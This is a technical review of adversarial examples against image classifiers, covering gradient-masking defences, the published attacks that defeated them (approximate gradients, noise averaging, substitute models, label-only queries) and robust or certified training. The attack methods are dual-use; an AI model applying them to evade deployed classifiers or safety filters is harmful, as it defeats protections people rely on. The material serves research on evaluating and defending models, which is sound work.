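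Majority is less extreme. With 10,001 random bits, the difference between the number of 1s and 0s averages about 80, so an attacker can usually reverse the answer by choosing about 40 bits to flip, or 0.4% of the input. Flipping 40 random bits typically changes the difference by only about 13, because most of the flips cancel, as random changes did in the linear model with 10,000 inputs.

χ₁ is also an average over random directions. A network with χ₁ close to 1 can therefore stretch a few directions much more than the rest, and an attacker can look for those directions. Ordinary image classifiers, which handle random noise well but not changes chosen to fool them, have this combination of properties.

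A model with a few well-hidden errors could also have low average sensitivity, so exploding gradients and steep minima are no reason to think that gradient descent could not train it.

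## Does removing the gradient stop an attacker?

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) considers, as a thought experiment, an image classifier that shows users only the most probable label and hides the probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph a 99.9% chance of showing an aeroplane and a 0.1% chance of showing a cat. An attacker who can see these probabilities can find out which tiny changes to the pixels make "cat" slightly more likely. If the output is only "aeroplane", a tiny change usually has no visible effect and the gradient is zero. However, the classifier still misclassifies every image it misclassified before.

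*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that make a model's input gradient useless to an attacker without removing the harmful inputs. Masking is the most direct way to make a trained model hash-like, because it can leave the parameter gradient intact for training. It would be enough to stop an attacker if the harmful inputs were as hard to find as SHA-256 collisions.

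### Defensive distillation

A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns each label's score into a probability. It raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their total. Dividing all the scores by a temperature T greater than 1 before this step makes the probabilities more even.

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) introduced defensive distillation, which trains two networks of the same design. The first learns from ordinary labels at a high temperature. Its output probabilities, such as 60% for the digit 7 and 40% for the digit 1, then serve as labels for the second network, which trains at the same temperature. The defender uses the second network with the temperature set back to 1. The softer labels were supposed to teach it a smoother function that small input changes would barely affect. In the original tests,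 the attack success rate fell from 95% to under 0.5%, and the input gradients shrank by a factor of 10^30.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* explains that the real cause was rounding. Training at a temperature of 100 divides the network's scores by 100, so the network learns scores about 100 times larger than usual. The defender then removes the division after training. If the correct label's score is 500 ahead of the others, their probabilities are about e^-500, or 10^-217. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the loss and its gradient are zero too.

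An attacker can divide the scores by 100 again. This does not change which score is highest, so an image that fools the network with the division also fools it without. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the scores this way and made two other small changes to a standard attack. On MNIST, they got the distilled network to give a wrong answer of their choice for 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. They concluded that the distilled network was no more resistant to such attacks than an unprotected one.

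### Discretised inputs

Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to prevent the linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Most tiny changes to a pixel leave its encoding the same and the rest flip a digit, so the input gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training still works because all the weights come after the encoding, so the parameter gradient never has to pass through it.

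Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got around this with an approximate gradient. They ran the network forwards with the encoding unchanged, then replaced each jump with a ramp, which has a usable slope, when working backwards through the layers.

Rounding shows why such an approximation can work. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth, and an attacker raises 1,000 evenly spread values by 0.03 each. About 300 of them cross a rounding threshold and go up by 0.1, while the rest stay the same. The average rise is about 0.03, the same as without rounding. The attacker can therefore ignore the rounding when choosing how to change the pixels and apply it when checking the result.

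People who train networks with discrete parts use the same trick. A neuron that outputs only −1 or 1 has no useful slope, so the backward pass can treat the neuron's output as equal to its input. This is the straight-through estimator, and Athalye and colleagues describe the simplest version of their attack as the same method applied to the input. If a defender puts a discrete part in the middle of a network, gradient descent needs an approximate gradient to train the layers before it, and an attacker can use that approximation too. A discrete part at the start needs no such approximation for training, but it has to keep similar images similar or the classifier would lose accuracy, so an attacker can usually approximate it with a smooth function.

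Thermometer encoding had a reported accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.031. The new attack reduced this to 0%. With adversarial training added, the reported accuracy was 80%, and the new attack reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47%. The combination did worse because the encoding weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

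### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Thermometer encoding was one of nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference that Athalye and colleagues examined. They assumed an attacker who knows the model's design and weights. Seven of the nine relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from the design of the defence. It describes three kinds:

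- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step of the computation is discontinuous or numerically unstable. The attacker replaces that step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence adds randomness. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs. For a defence that switched off random neurons, averaging ten runs at each step was enough.
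- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defence puts the input through a very long computation, such as a loop that repeatedly cleans up the image. If the cleaned image looks much like the original, the attacker can skip the loop on the backward pass.

The new attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences. These four had reported an accuracy under attack that allows a direct comparison:

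| Defence | Type of obfuscated gradient | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding a picture from patches of clean ones (ImageNet) | Shattered, and in some versions stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
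| PixelDefend, which cleans up images with a generative model (CIFAR-10) | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

The seventh defence, which was tested on handwritten digits, kept 55% accuracy. The two defences that did not obfuscate their gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either one's accuracy below what its designers had claimed.

### Winner-take-all networks

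In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) deliberately masked the gradient. They wanted the network's adversarial examples to be "evasive rather than eliminated", which amounts to computational robustness. Each layer keeps its largest values, typically the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero.

A layer of 1,000 neurons might keep its 100 largest values and set the rest to zero. If a tiny input change swaps the neurons ranked 100th and 101st, one value drops to zero and another jumps up from zero. This can change the ranking in the next layer, and then in the one after that, much as each round of a hash spreads a small change further.

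Changing the weights also causes jumps, but these do little harm to training. The paper proves that in a wide enough layer, different training inputs very probably activate entirely different sets of neurons. In practice the sets overlap somewhat, but a small change to the weights still alters few of them at once, and averaging the loss over many examples smooths out the jumps. The defender can therefore still train the network with the parameter gradient, even though the input gradient is no longer useful to an attacker.

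On CIFAR-10, the winner-take-all network was slightly less accurate on unaltered images than the same network with ReLU neurons (89.3% compared with 92.9%). Under attack, its accuracy was 13.1%, while the ReLU network's was 0%. Adversarial training raised these figures to about 50% and 43.6%. Xiao and colleagues knew of no smooth approximation to their network and argued that the errors of any such approximation would build up from layer to layer.

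Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke this defence without one, and broke 12 other defences, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They found that the loss around an image consists of flat stretches separated by jumps, so the gradient at any point describes only the stretch it is on. They therefore estimated the average slope over a wider region, using 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps. The attack reduced accuracy from 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the version with adversarial training. As with thermometer encoding, masking the gradient had made the adversarial training ineffective.

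This attack evaluates the network about two million times per image, which is far more than an ordinary gradient attack needs but tiny compared with the 2^128 operations needed to find a SHA-256 collision. It works because a useful classifier has to label most slightly noisy copies of a photograph correctly, so its average output over a small region depends on what the photograph shows and changes gradually as the region moves. This was true of the winner-take-all network even though its individual outputs jumped like a hash's. A hash's average output has no slope to follow, because each output bit is 1 for about half the inputs in any region.

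### Finding directions from queries

An attacker who can only send images to a classifier and read its outputs can still estimate the input gradient. If the outputs include probabilities, the attacker can shift the image slightly in one direction, then in the opposite direction. The difference in probability, divided by the distance between the two shifted images, approximates the slope along that direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so testing them all takes 6,144 queries at two queries per value, though a sample of random directions can give a useful estimate with fewer.

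An attacker can succeed using only the model's labels by starting from an image that already gets the wrong label. The attacker moves it towards the original photograph until the label is about to change, then tries small random nudges. The nudges that keep the wrong label show which way the boundary between the labels faces, so the attacker can move along it to a point closer to the original. Tramèr and colleagues point out that label-only attacks can work as well as gradient attacks if they run for long enough.

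Numerical tricks that destabilise the gradient don't stop query attacks either. One of the 13 defences computed the exponential of each score and then took the logarithm. This leaves the score unchanged in theory, but it made the gradient unstable, and deleting the step was enough to break the defence.

### Attacking a substitute

The other route is to train a substitute, a smooth model that imitates the target, and attack that instead. In an experiment by Papernot and colleagues, the attacker used the target to label 100 handwritten digits and trained a substitute on them. The attacker then copied each image, shifted the copy in a direction that quickly changed the substitute's output, and used the target to label the copies too. Each round doubled the number of images, so three rounds gave 800. Finally, the attacker used the substitute's gradient to make adversarial examples and sent them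 to the target.

The targets were digit classifiers that the researchers had trained through automated services at Amazon and Google, without access to the resulting models. After 800 queries, Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples and Google's misclassified 88.94%. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range, which is easy to see and about ten times the limit in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The same method evaded defensive distillation at all three temperatures tested.

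The attack succeeds when adversarial examples transfer, which means that inputs made to fool one model also fool another. Transfer is common because models trained on the same task learn many of the same patterns, including the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found. Transfer attacks are less reliable than querying the target directly. Tramèr and colleagues say that the best ones typically succeed less than half the time, and that success depends on how similar the substitute is to the target. Errors specific to one network, such as Nakkiran's "bugs", rarely transfer, so an attacker has to look for them with queries or with the model's own weights.

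Attacking through a substitute can also show whether training has removed a model's errors or only hidden them. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.15. When they then attacked it with changes of 0.3, using its own gradient caused errors 10% of the time, and using a substitute's gradient caused errors 39% of the time. An attacker with less information should not do better, so the classifier must still have had errors that its own gradient did not lead to. After training with changes of up to 0.3, both attacks succeeded only about 1% of the time.

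### When the attacker cannot learn the same thing

These results suggest that an attacker can usually learn whatever a defender can learn from data. To train a model, the defender needs examples from which a standard method can learn the task. An attacker with similar examples can use the same method to learn a similar function, then follow that function's gradient. This is only a rule of thumb, and it fails when the defender has something the attacker cannot obtain.

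Keeping data secret might make it harder for an attacker to train a substitute model. If the target classifies an unusual kind of medical scan, for example, outsiders may have no similar scans. But they may not need many, because the target supplies the labels. Papernot and colleagues needed only 100 realistic images of digits to start with. When they used random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn.

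A defender can also limit queries. A service could plausibly block a user who sends two million nearly identical images, but 800 queries are much harder to notice, and attackers can spread them across many accounts. Athalye and colleagues argue that any convincing test of a defence should let the attacker send queries and know the model's design and training method. They also reject artificial limits on computing power, since making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make the model more robust.

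A secret key, such as a random number that changes how the model works, is a stronger exception because nobody can learn it by training on the same task. SHA-256 resists attack without needing a secret.

### One changed sign

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini demonstrated an attack on a defence that had just appeared at a top computer security conference. The defended model classified 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. When Carlini ran the designers' own attack on part of the data, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack should not make a model more accurate, so the gradient was apparently pointing the wrong way. Carlini changed one sign in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

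The talk does not name the defence, but the details match SABRE, which filters noise out of an image before classifying it. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes four attacks on four successive versions of SABRE's code. The changed sign is the last of these attacks, and accuracy falls to 4%.

The first version replaced the filter's gradient with an approximation, although the filter already had a usable gradient. Removing the approximation reduced accuracy to 0%. The second version rounded the inputs with a function whose slope was negative almost everywhere, so an attacker following it moved away from the errors. Carlini broke this version by inserting an approximate gradient. The third version rounded the inputs without smoothing, which made the gradient zero. Carlini broke it by leaving out the rounding while searching for adversarial examples.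 These two attacks each reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

The original SABRE paper reported about 93% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel value by 0.5, which is impossible because such changes can turn every picture into the same plain grey. SABRE's designers replied that this objection was sound in theory but did not guarantee that an attack would find such changes. Their reply would support a claim of computational robustness if the changes were hard to find, but turning a picture grey takes no search. They also said they had left attacks designed specifically against SABRE for future work.

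Masking can also occur without a bug or a discontinuous step. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a classifier with an extra network that processes the image first. The gradient was strongly masked even though every part was differentiable, and a check for numerical faults did not explain the masking.

### The multi-scale ensemble

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a more promising defence, inspired partly by the small movements of the human eye. It makes copies of an image at four resolutions, adds noise and random shifts, and feeds them into one network. Classifiers attached to several layers then make separate predictions. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car, the middle layers still mostly detect a dog.

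The defence combines the layers' predictions by adjusting the scores so that no layer or label can dominate, then using a high but not the highest score for each label (the third-highest in the released code). An attacker therefore has to fool several layers at once. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence without adversarial training against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 8/255. They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Attacks on the model also produced changes that looked to people like the target class, which suggested that its gradient was meaningful.

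Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the gradient was masked all the same. The random noise made the loss extremely spiky. The rule for combining scores added to the problem, because the layer that supplies the third-highest score can change as the attacker alters the image. They trained the defence with the released code and attacked 100 test images, adding one improvement at a time:

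| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Simple gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, but using the gradient of a copy that averages the layers' scores | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with the gradient averaged over many random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more computation and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

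The largest single improvement on CIFAR-10 came from attacking the averaging copy, a very close substitute for the real model. All of these techniques existed before 2024.

The defence still did better than an ordinary network, whose accuracy under such attacks is close to zero, though a stronger attack might remove the defence's remaining accuracy. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported their highest figures for larger models, including some with adversarial training, but Zhang and colleagues could not test those models because they were not public. The first version of the re-evaluation exaggerated the defence's weakness because a bug allowed changes up to ten times larger than the budget. Fort found the bug, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version.

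In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues described robustness to small image changes as still largely unsolved and said that many tests of defences lacked rigour.

### Models trained without gradients

Some models, such as decision trees, have no gradient to remove. A decision tree classifies an image by applying a series of tests, such as whether a particular pixel is brighter than 0.4, and each result determines the next test. The training program picks tests that separate the labels well, without using gradients. The tree's output stays constant until some pixel crosses a threshold, when it may jump.

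This makes trees harder to imitate. In experiments by Papernot and colleagues, neural-network substitutes agreed with most types of digit classifier on about 80% of test images, but with a decision tree on only 63%. Trees can still be attacked, and *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended substitute attacks to them. An attacker who has the tree does not need a substitute. Each path through the tree ends in a label and requires certain pixels to lie in certain ranges, so a program can check every path to a wrong label and pick the one that needs the smallest change. A path with ten questions never requires changing more than ten pixels. Single trees are also much less accurate than neural networks on photographs.

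For large collections of decision trees, finding the smallest harmful change is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. This offers less protection than it seems to, because the same problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, which are easy to attack in practice. An attacker only needs a harmful change within the size limit, not the smallest one.

Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks*, trained a neural network on the 0-1 loss, which counts wrong answers. Each neuron outputs only −1 or 1, so there is no useful gradient for training or attack. Their program picks 128 weights of a neuron at random, tries changing each by a fixed amount, and selects the change that most reduces the number of errors on a large sample of the training images. It keeps the change only if the number of errors on the full training set also falls.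 Because the result depends heavily on the random starting weights, they trained 100 networks and took a majority vote.

The experiments used only two CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes and cars, and mostly networks with 20 hidden neurons. On unaltered images, a larger version was about as accurate as two simple convolutional networks, so it lost little accuracy at this scale, but those networks are weak by modern standards. Under a substitute attack that could change each pixel value by up to 0.125, the 0-1 networks kept 40% accuracy, while comparable networks trained with gradients fell to almost zero. Random guessing would get 50%, so 40% is not useful robustness.

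A label-only query attack gave a similar result. Across four test images, the smallest change it found that fooled the network had an average Euclidean length of 2.23 for the 0-1 networks and 0.86 for standard ones, although the 0-1 networks were slightly easier to fool on one image. These lengths are only upper limits, since a longer search might find smaller changes, and Xue and colleagues cut theirs short to save time. They also did not report an attack that used the networks' weights. An attacker who had the weights could replace each jump with a smooth curve, as people do when they train networks of this type with gradients.

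Training is the larger obstacle. Minimising the 0-1 loss is NP-hard even for a single neuron, and testing weights one at a time would be extremely slow for a network with billions of them.

Language models take discrete text as input, which makes gradient attacks less effective, but Rando and colleagues report that people still find successful attacks by hand.

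## What does it cost to train a model that ignores small changes?

Gradient masking leaves a model's errors in place and makes them harder to find. An alternative is to try to remove the errors by training the model so that its output changes little around each training example. Both of the defences that kept their claimed accuracy when Athalye and colleagues attacked them in 2018 worked this way. This approach takes more computation, lowers accuracy and requires a larger model. It also makes training harder, because a model whose output varies smoothly with its inputs can have a training loss that changes abruptly as its weights are adjusted.

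### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry, Makelov and colleagues proposed minimising the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

```
minimise over θ:
    average over (x, y) of  [ maximum over δ of  loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]
```

Here θ stands for all the weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, and δ for any change within the perturbation budget. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. One training step goes as follows:

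1. The program draws a batch of examples and moves each input to a random point within the budget.
2. It computes the input gradient, moves every input value slightly up or down according to the gradient's sign, and pulls any value that has left the budget back to the edge.
3. It repeats step 2 several times, typically ten for CIFAR-10.
4. It computes the parameter gradient of the loss on the altered inputs, with their correct labels, and moves the weights a small step against it.

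Steps 1 to 3 are an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which increases the loss despite its name. With ten repetitions, training runs the network forwards and backwards 11 times for each weight update, so it takes about 11 times as much computation as usual.

Step 4 treats the altered inputs as fixed, although a change in the weights would also change the best attack. John Danskin's theorem from the 1960s justifies this. If a single input gives the worst loss, the gradient of the maximum loss is the gradient of the loss at that input. Problems arise when two quite different inputs give almost equally high losses.

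### A rougher loss landscape

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, analysed what the inner maximum does to the outer problem. They assumed that the ordinary loss is smooth, so that its parameter gradient changes gradually with both the weights and the input. For any two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, the parameter gradients of the worst-case loss then satisfy

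```
|| gradient at θ₁ − gradient at θ₂ ||  ≤  A || θ₁ − θ₂ ||  +  2 ε B
```

A measures how fast the ordinary parameter gradient changes with the weights, B measures how fast it changes with the input, and ε is the budget. As the two weight settings get closer, the first term on the right shrinks to zero but the second does not. The gradient can therefore jump between neighbouring settings, and the largest possible jump grows with the budget.

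A model with one weight θ and one input, x = 1, shows such a jump. Its loss is ln(1 + e^(θx)), so training lowers θ. An attacker who can change x by at most ε increases the loss by raising x to 1 + ε when θ is positive and lowering it to 1 − ε when θ is negative. As θ rises through zero, the best attack switches from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and the slope of the worst-case loss jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2. If ε is 0.6, the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8.

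With a budget of 1.2, the slope goes from −0.1 to 1.1, and the lowest point of the loss is now at θ = 0, where the model ignores its input. Liu and colleagues proved that, similarly, the best any linear classifier can do beyond a certain budget is give the same output for every input.

Liu and colleagues found related problems in deep networks. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with larger budgets were slower to leave the region around their starting weights, and some training runs never got beyond giving every input the same answer. The parameter gradient was still large at the end of training, whereas in ordinary training it had almost vanished. The minima were also sharper. Shifting the trained weights a little in a random direction hardly changed the best attacks, but shifting them in the direction of greatest curvature changed the attacks dramatically and raised the error under attack.

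*Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2021) points out that the inequality is only an upper limit and does not prove that a jump occurs. If the worst input moves gradually as the weights change, the worst-case loss is still smooth. For a linear classifier and a Euclidean budget, the best attack points along the weights and turns gradually with them, so the loss is smooth except where all the weights are zero. Under the max norm, which most image benchmarks use, the best attack sits at a corner of a cube and switches to another corner whenever a weight changes sign.

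Kanai and colleagues also found that flattening the loss with respect to the input tends to make its gradient with respect to the weights change faster. If the loss barely varies near its highest point, a slight change to the weights can move that point, and therefore the attack, a long way. Making a model more stable can therefore make the next training step less reliable. They suggest this as a possible reason why adversarial training is hard.

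Starting with a budget of zero and raising it gradually helps somewhat. For MNIST digits with a budget of 0.4, this warm-up reduced the error under Liu and colleagues' strongest attack from 19.6% to 16.8%. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the error fell from 57.3% to 55.7%.

Adversarial training works least well on small networks. Liu and colleagues note that people can make small robust networks by training large ones and then deleting most of the connections. So weights that make a small network robust often exist, but adversarial training with a fixed budget does not find them.

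### Smoother neurons

The slope of a ReLU neuron jumps from 0 to 1 as its weighted sum passes zero. Adversarial training uses that slope twice in each step, to alter the inputs and to update the weights. In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), Xie, Tan and colleagues tested whether the jump does harm. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet images whose pixel values could each be altered by up to 4/255. The network always computed its outputs with ReLU, but in some runs the backward pass used the slope of a close, smooth approximation of ReLU.

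| Where training used the smooth slope | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Altering the inputs | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Better slopes for the attack produced harder training examples, which raised robustness but slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. Better slopes for the weight updates improved both. Using the smooth curve in the forward pass as well raised accuracy under attack to 38.7%. Another smooth neuron, SILU, reached 42.3% under attack and 69.7% on unaltered images. Training for twice as long with ReLU raised ordinary accuracy but lowered robustness by 1.8 points.

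Xie and colleagues call these gains "free" relative to adversarial training on ReLU networks. The robust ResNet-50 with SILU neurons was still about seven percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than an ordinary ResNet-50, which classified 76.8% of them correctly.

### The most robust image classifiers

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on submitted models and lowers a model's score if somebody finds a better attack. Its CIFAR-10 list allows changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value:

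| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0% |
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best model (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the best model, described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which is a very large network, on 300 million synthetic images and the 50,000 real ones. The best score in 2020 was already 65.87%, and it has risen by about two points a year since then.

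The same paper also measures how robustness grows with model size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. Robustness rises slowly and levels off near 90%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that this is partly because some of the altered images also fool people, so no classifier should score 100% on this test.

For ImageNet, the top RobustBench entry has 78.80% accuracy on unaltered images and 62.12% under AutoAttack with a smaller budget of 4/255. The second figure may overstate the model's robustness because the model uses MeanSparse, an extra step that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, an attack that replaced this step with a smooth approximation cut a MeanSparse model's score from 75.28% to 73.10%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported a higher ImageNet figure,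 71.0% under AutoAttack, for a network with a billion weights trained on a billion images.

### Guarantees from a Lipschitz bound

These scores are upper limits on robustness, because a stronger attack could lower any of them. A proof that no attack can succeed gives a lower limit, and the simplest kind of proof uses a Lipschitz constant. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input a distance r never moves its output by more than L times r.

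Suppose that a network's list of scores, one per label, has Lipschitz constant L in Euclidean distance. Let the margin be the gap between the highest score and the next. The label cannot change until that gap closes, and a move of length r can narrow the gap by at most √2 × L × r. The label is therefore safe for every change shorter than

```
margin / (√2 × L)
```

With a margin of 1 and L = 1, the safe radius is about 0.71. Dividing all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the radius, because it divides both L and the margin by 1,000.

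Computing the exact Lipschitz constant L of a large network is infeasible, but multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector gives an upper bound. If each of ten layers can double a vector's length, the bound is 1,024, and even a margin of 5 guarantees a radius of only 0.003. Designers of Lipschitz networks therefore hold every layer's factor at 1.

This makes training harder because if a layer's largest factor is 1, most directions usually shrink, and over many layers the gradient vanishes. Making each weight matrix preserve lengths avoids this, but ReLU neurons still lose part of the signal. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, proved that a network of this type with ReLU neurons can have an input gradient of length 1 almost everywhere only if it computes a linear function. They replaced ReLU with an operation that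 sorts the neurons' values in small groups, which keeps every value and so preserves the length of the vector they form.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a way to get a guarantee for any classifier, whatever its Lipschitz constant. The method adds random noise to an image, with standard deviation σ in every pixel value, and records the label. It does this many times and returns the most common label. If that label comes up with probability p, and p is more than one half, no change with a Euclidean length below

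```
radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)
```

can stop it being the most common. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed value stays below with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so noise with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64.

The formula comes from the case of a classifier with a flat boundary. If an image lies 1.28σ from the boundary, 90% of its noisy copies stay on the correct side. Moving the image 1.28σ puts it on the boundary, where half of the copies get each label. Cohen and colleagues proved that no classifier with the same p, however jagged its boundary, can lose its majority after a shorter move.

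The guarantee depends on the classifier giving the same label to most noisy copies of an image. A classifier that hashed each image to pick one of ten labels would give each label to about a tenth of the copies, so smoothing it would provide no guarantee.

Tramèr and colleagues also averaged over noise to find a usable slope in the winner-take-all network. The average output changes gradually, which limits the effect of a small attack but lets an attacker work out which direction to change the input in.

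Training is fairly easy, because gradient descent only has to fit noisy copies of the training images. Estimating p afterwards takes many runs of the network, 100,000 per image in the original experiments, and the guarantee itself has a small chance of being wrong. With σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly, and 49% correctly with a guaranteed radius of 0.5. That radius is small compared with a limit of 4/255 per pixel value, which allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to 6.1 on a standard ImageNet picture. More noise gives larger radii but hides more of the image.

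Such a guarantee means only that nearby images get the same label, which may be wrong. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn that people may rely too much on the word "guaranteed", and that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging these schemes.

### When tighter guarantees train worse

Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the loss that any allowed change to the input could cause. For each training example, the program computes a range that contains every value each neuron could take under those changes. It then combines the lowest possible score for the correct label with the highest possible scores for the others, and uses gradient descent to reduce the loss for that combination. Computing the exact ranges is infeasible, so the program uses wider ones and overestimates the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training underestimates it when its attack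 fails to find the worst change.

The loosest common method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which records only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Suppose an input lies between −1 and 1, two neurons each copy it, and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, but IBP does not record that the two neurons are equal, so it gives a range from −2 to 2. Tighter methods, such as CROWN, keep a formula that relates each neuron to the input, so the two copies cancel and the range is exactly 0.

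In practice, training with tighter ranges produces worse networks, even though the network does not have to handle values that can never occur. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same convolutional network with five methods and measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and provably keeps labeling correctly under any attack within the budget. The budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

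| Method | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Continuous in the weights? | Simple in the weights? | Certified accuracy, MNIST | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% | Ran out of memory |

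Across six combinations of data and network, a tighter method beat IBP only once, by 0.7 points.

For any given weights, hBox can certify every image that IBP can. The best weights for hBox must therefore be at least as good as the best for IBP. Training with hBox still gave worse results than training with IBP on both data sets, so gradient descent must have failed to find those weights.

Jovanović and colleagues trace the failure to two properties of the loss. One is that, with some methods, the loss jumps as the weights change. An example is a network with a single weight w that outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1 for inputs x between −1 and 1. CROWN computes a lower bound on the output by replacing the ReLU with one of two straight lines below it, depending on w. When w is 0 or just below, CROWN uses the flat line at zero, and the bound is 1, which is the network's true minimum. When w is just above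 0, CROWN uses the sloping line, and the bound drops to w, which is close to 0.

Suppose training adjusts w to raise this bound, and w is currently 0.1. The bound is also 0.1, and its gradient is positive, so following it increases w. Lowering w to 0 would make the bound jump to 1, but the gradient doesn't reflect this jump. IBP gives the correct bound of 1 on both sides of the jump.

The other property is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. (The paper's term for this is "sensitivity", but it concerns changes to the weights, not the input.) If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, IBP's bound is piecewise linear, while the bounds from DeepZ and CROWN are ratios of polynomials whose degree can multiply with every layer. For a network with five layers of weights and 100 neurons in each, the formula gives a worst-case degree of 5.4 billion. High-degree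 functions can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

Jovanović and colleagues also varied the jumps while controlling for tightness. They first loosened IBP by widening each range by a fixed amount, which at one setting gave 77.3% certified accuracy on MNIST. They then widened the ranges by an amount that repeatedly climbs to that fixed value and drops back to zero. These ranges are never wider than the first ones, so if only tightness mattered, they should train at least as well. Certified accuracy was 79.6% with few jumps, but it fell to 11.3% with a thousand times as many, about what a network gets by answering "1" for every digit.

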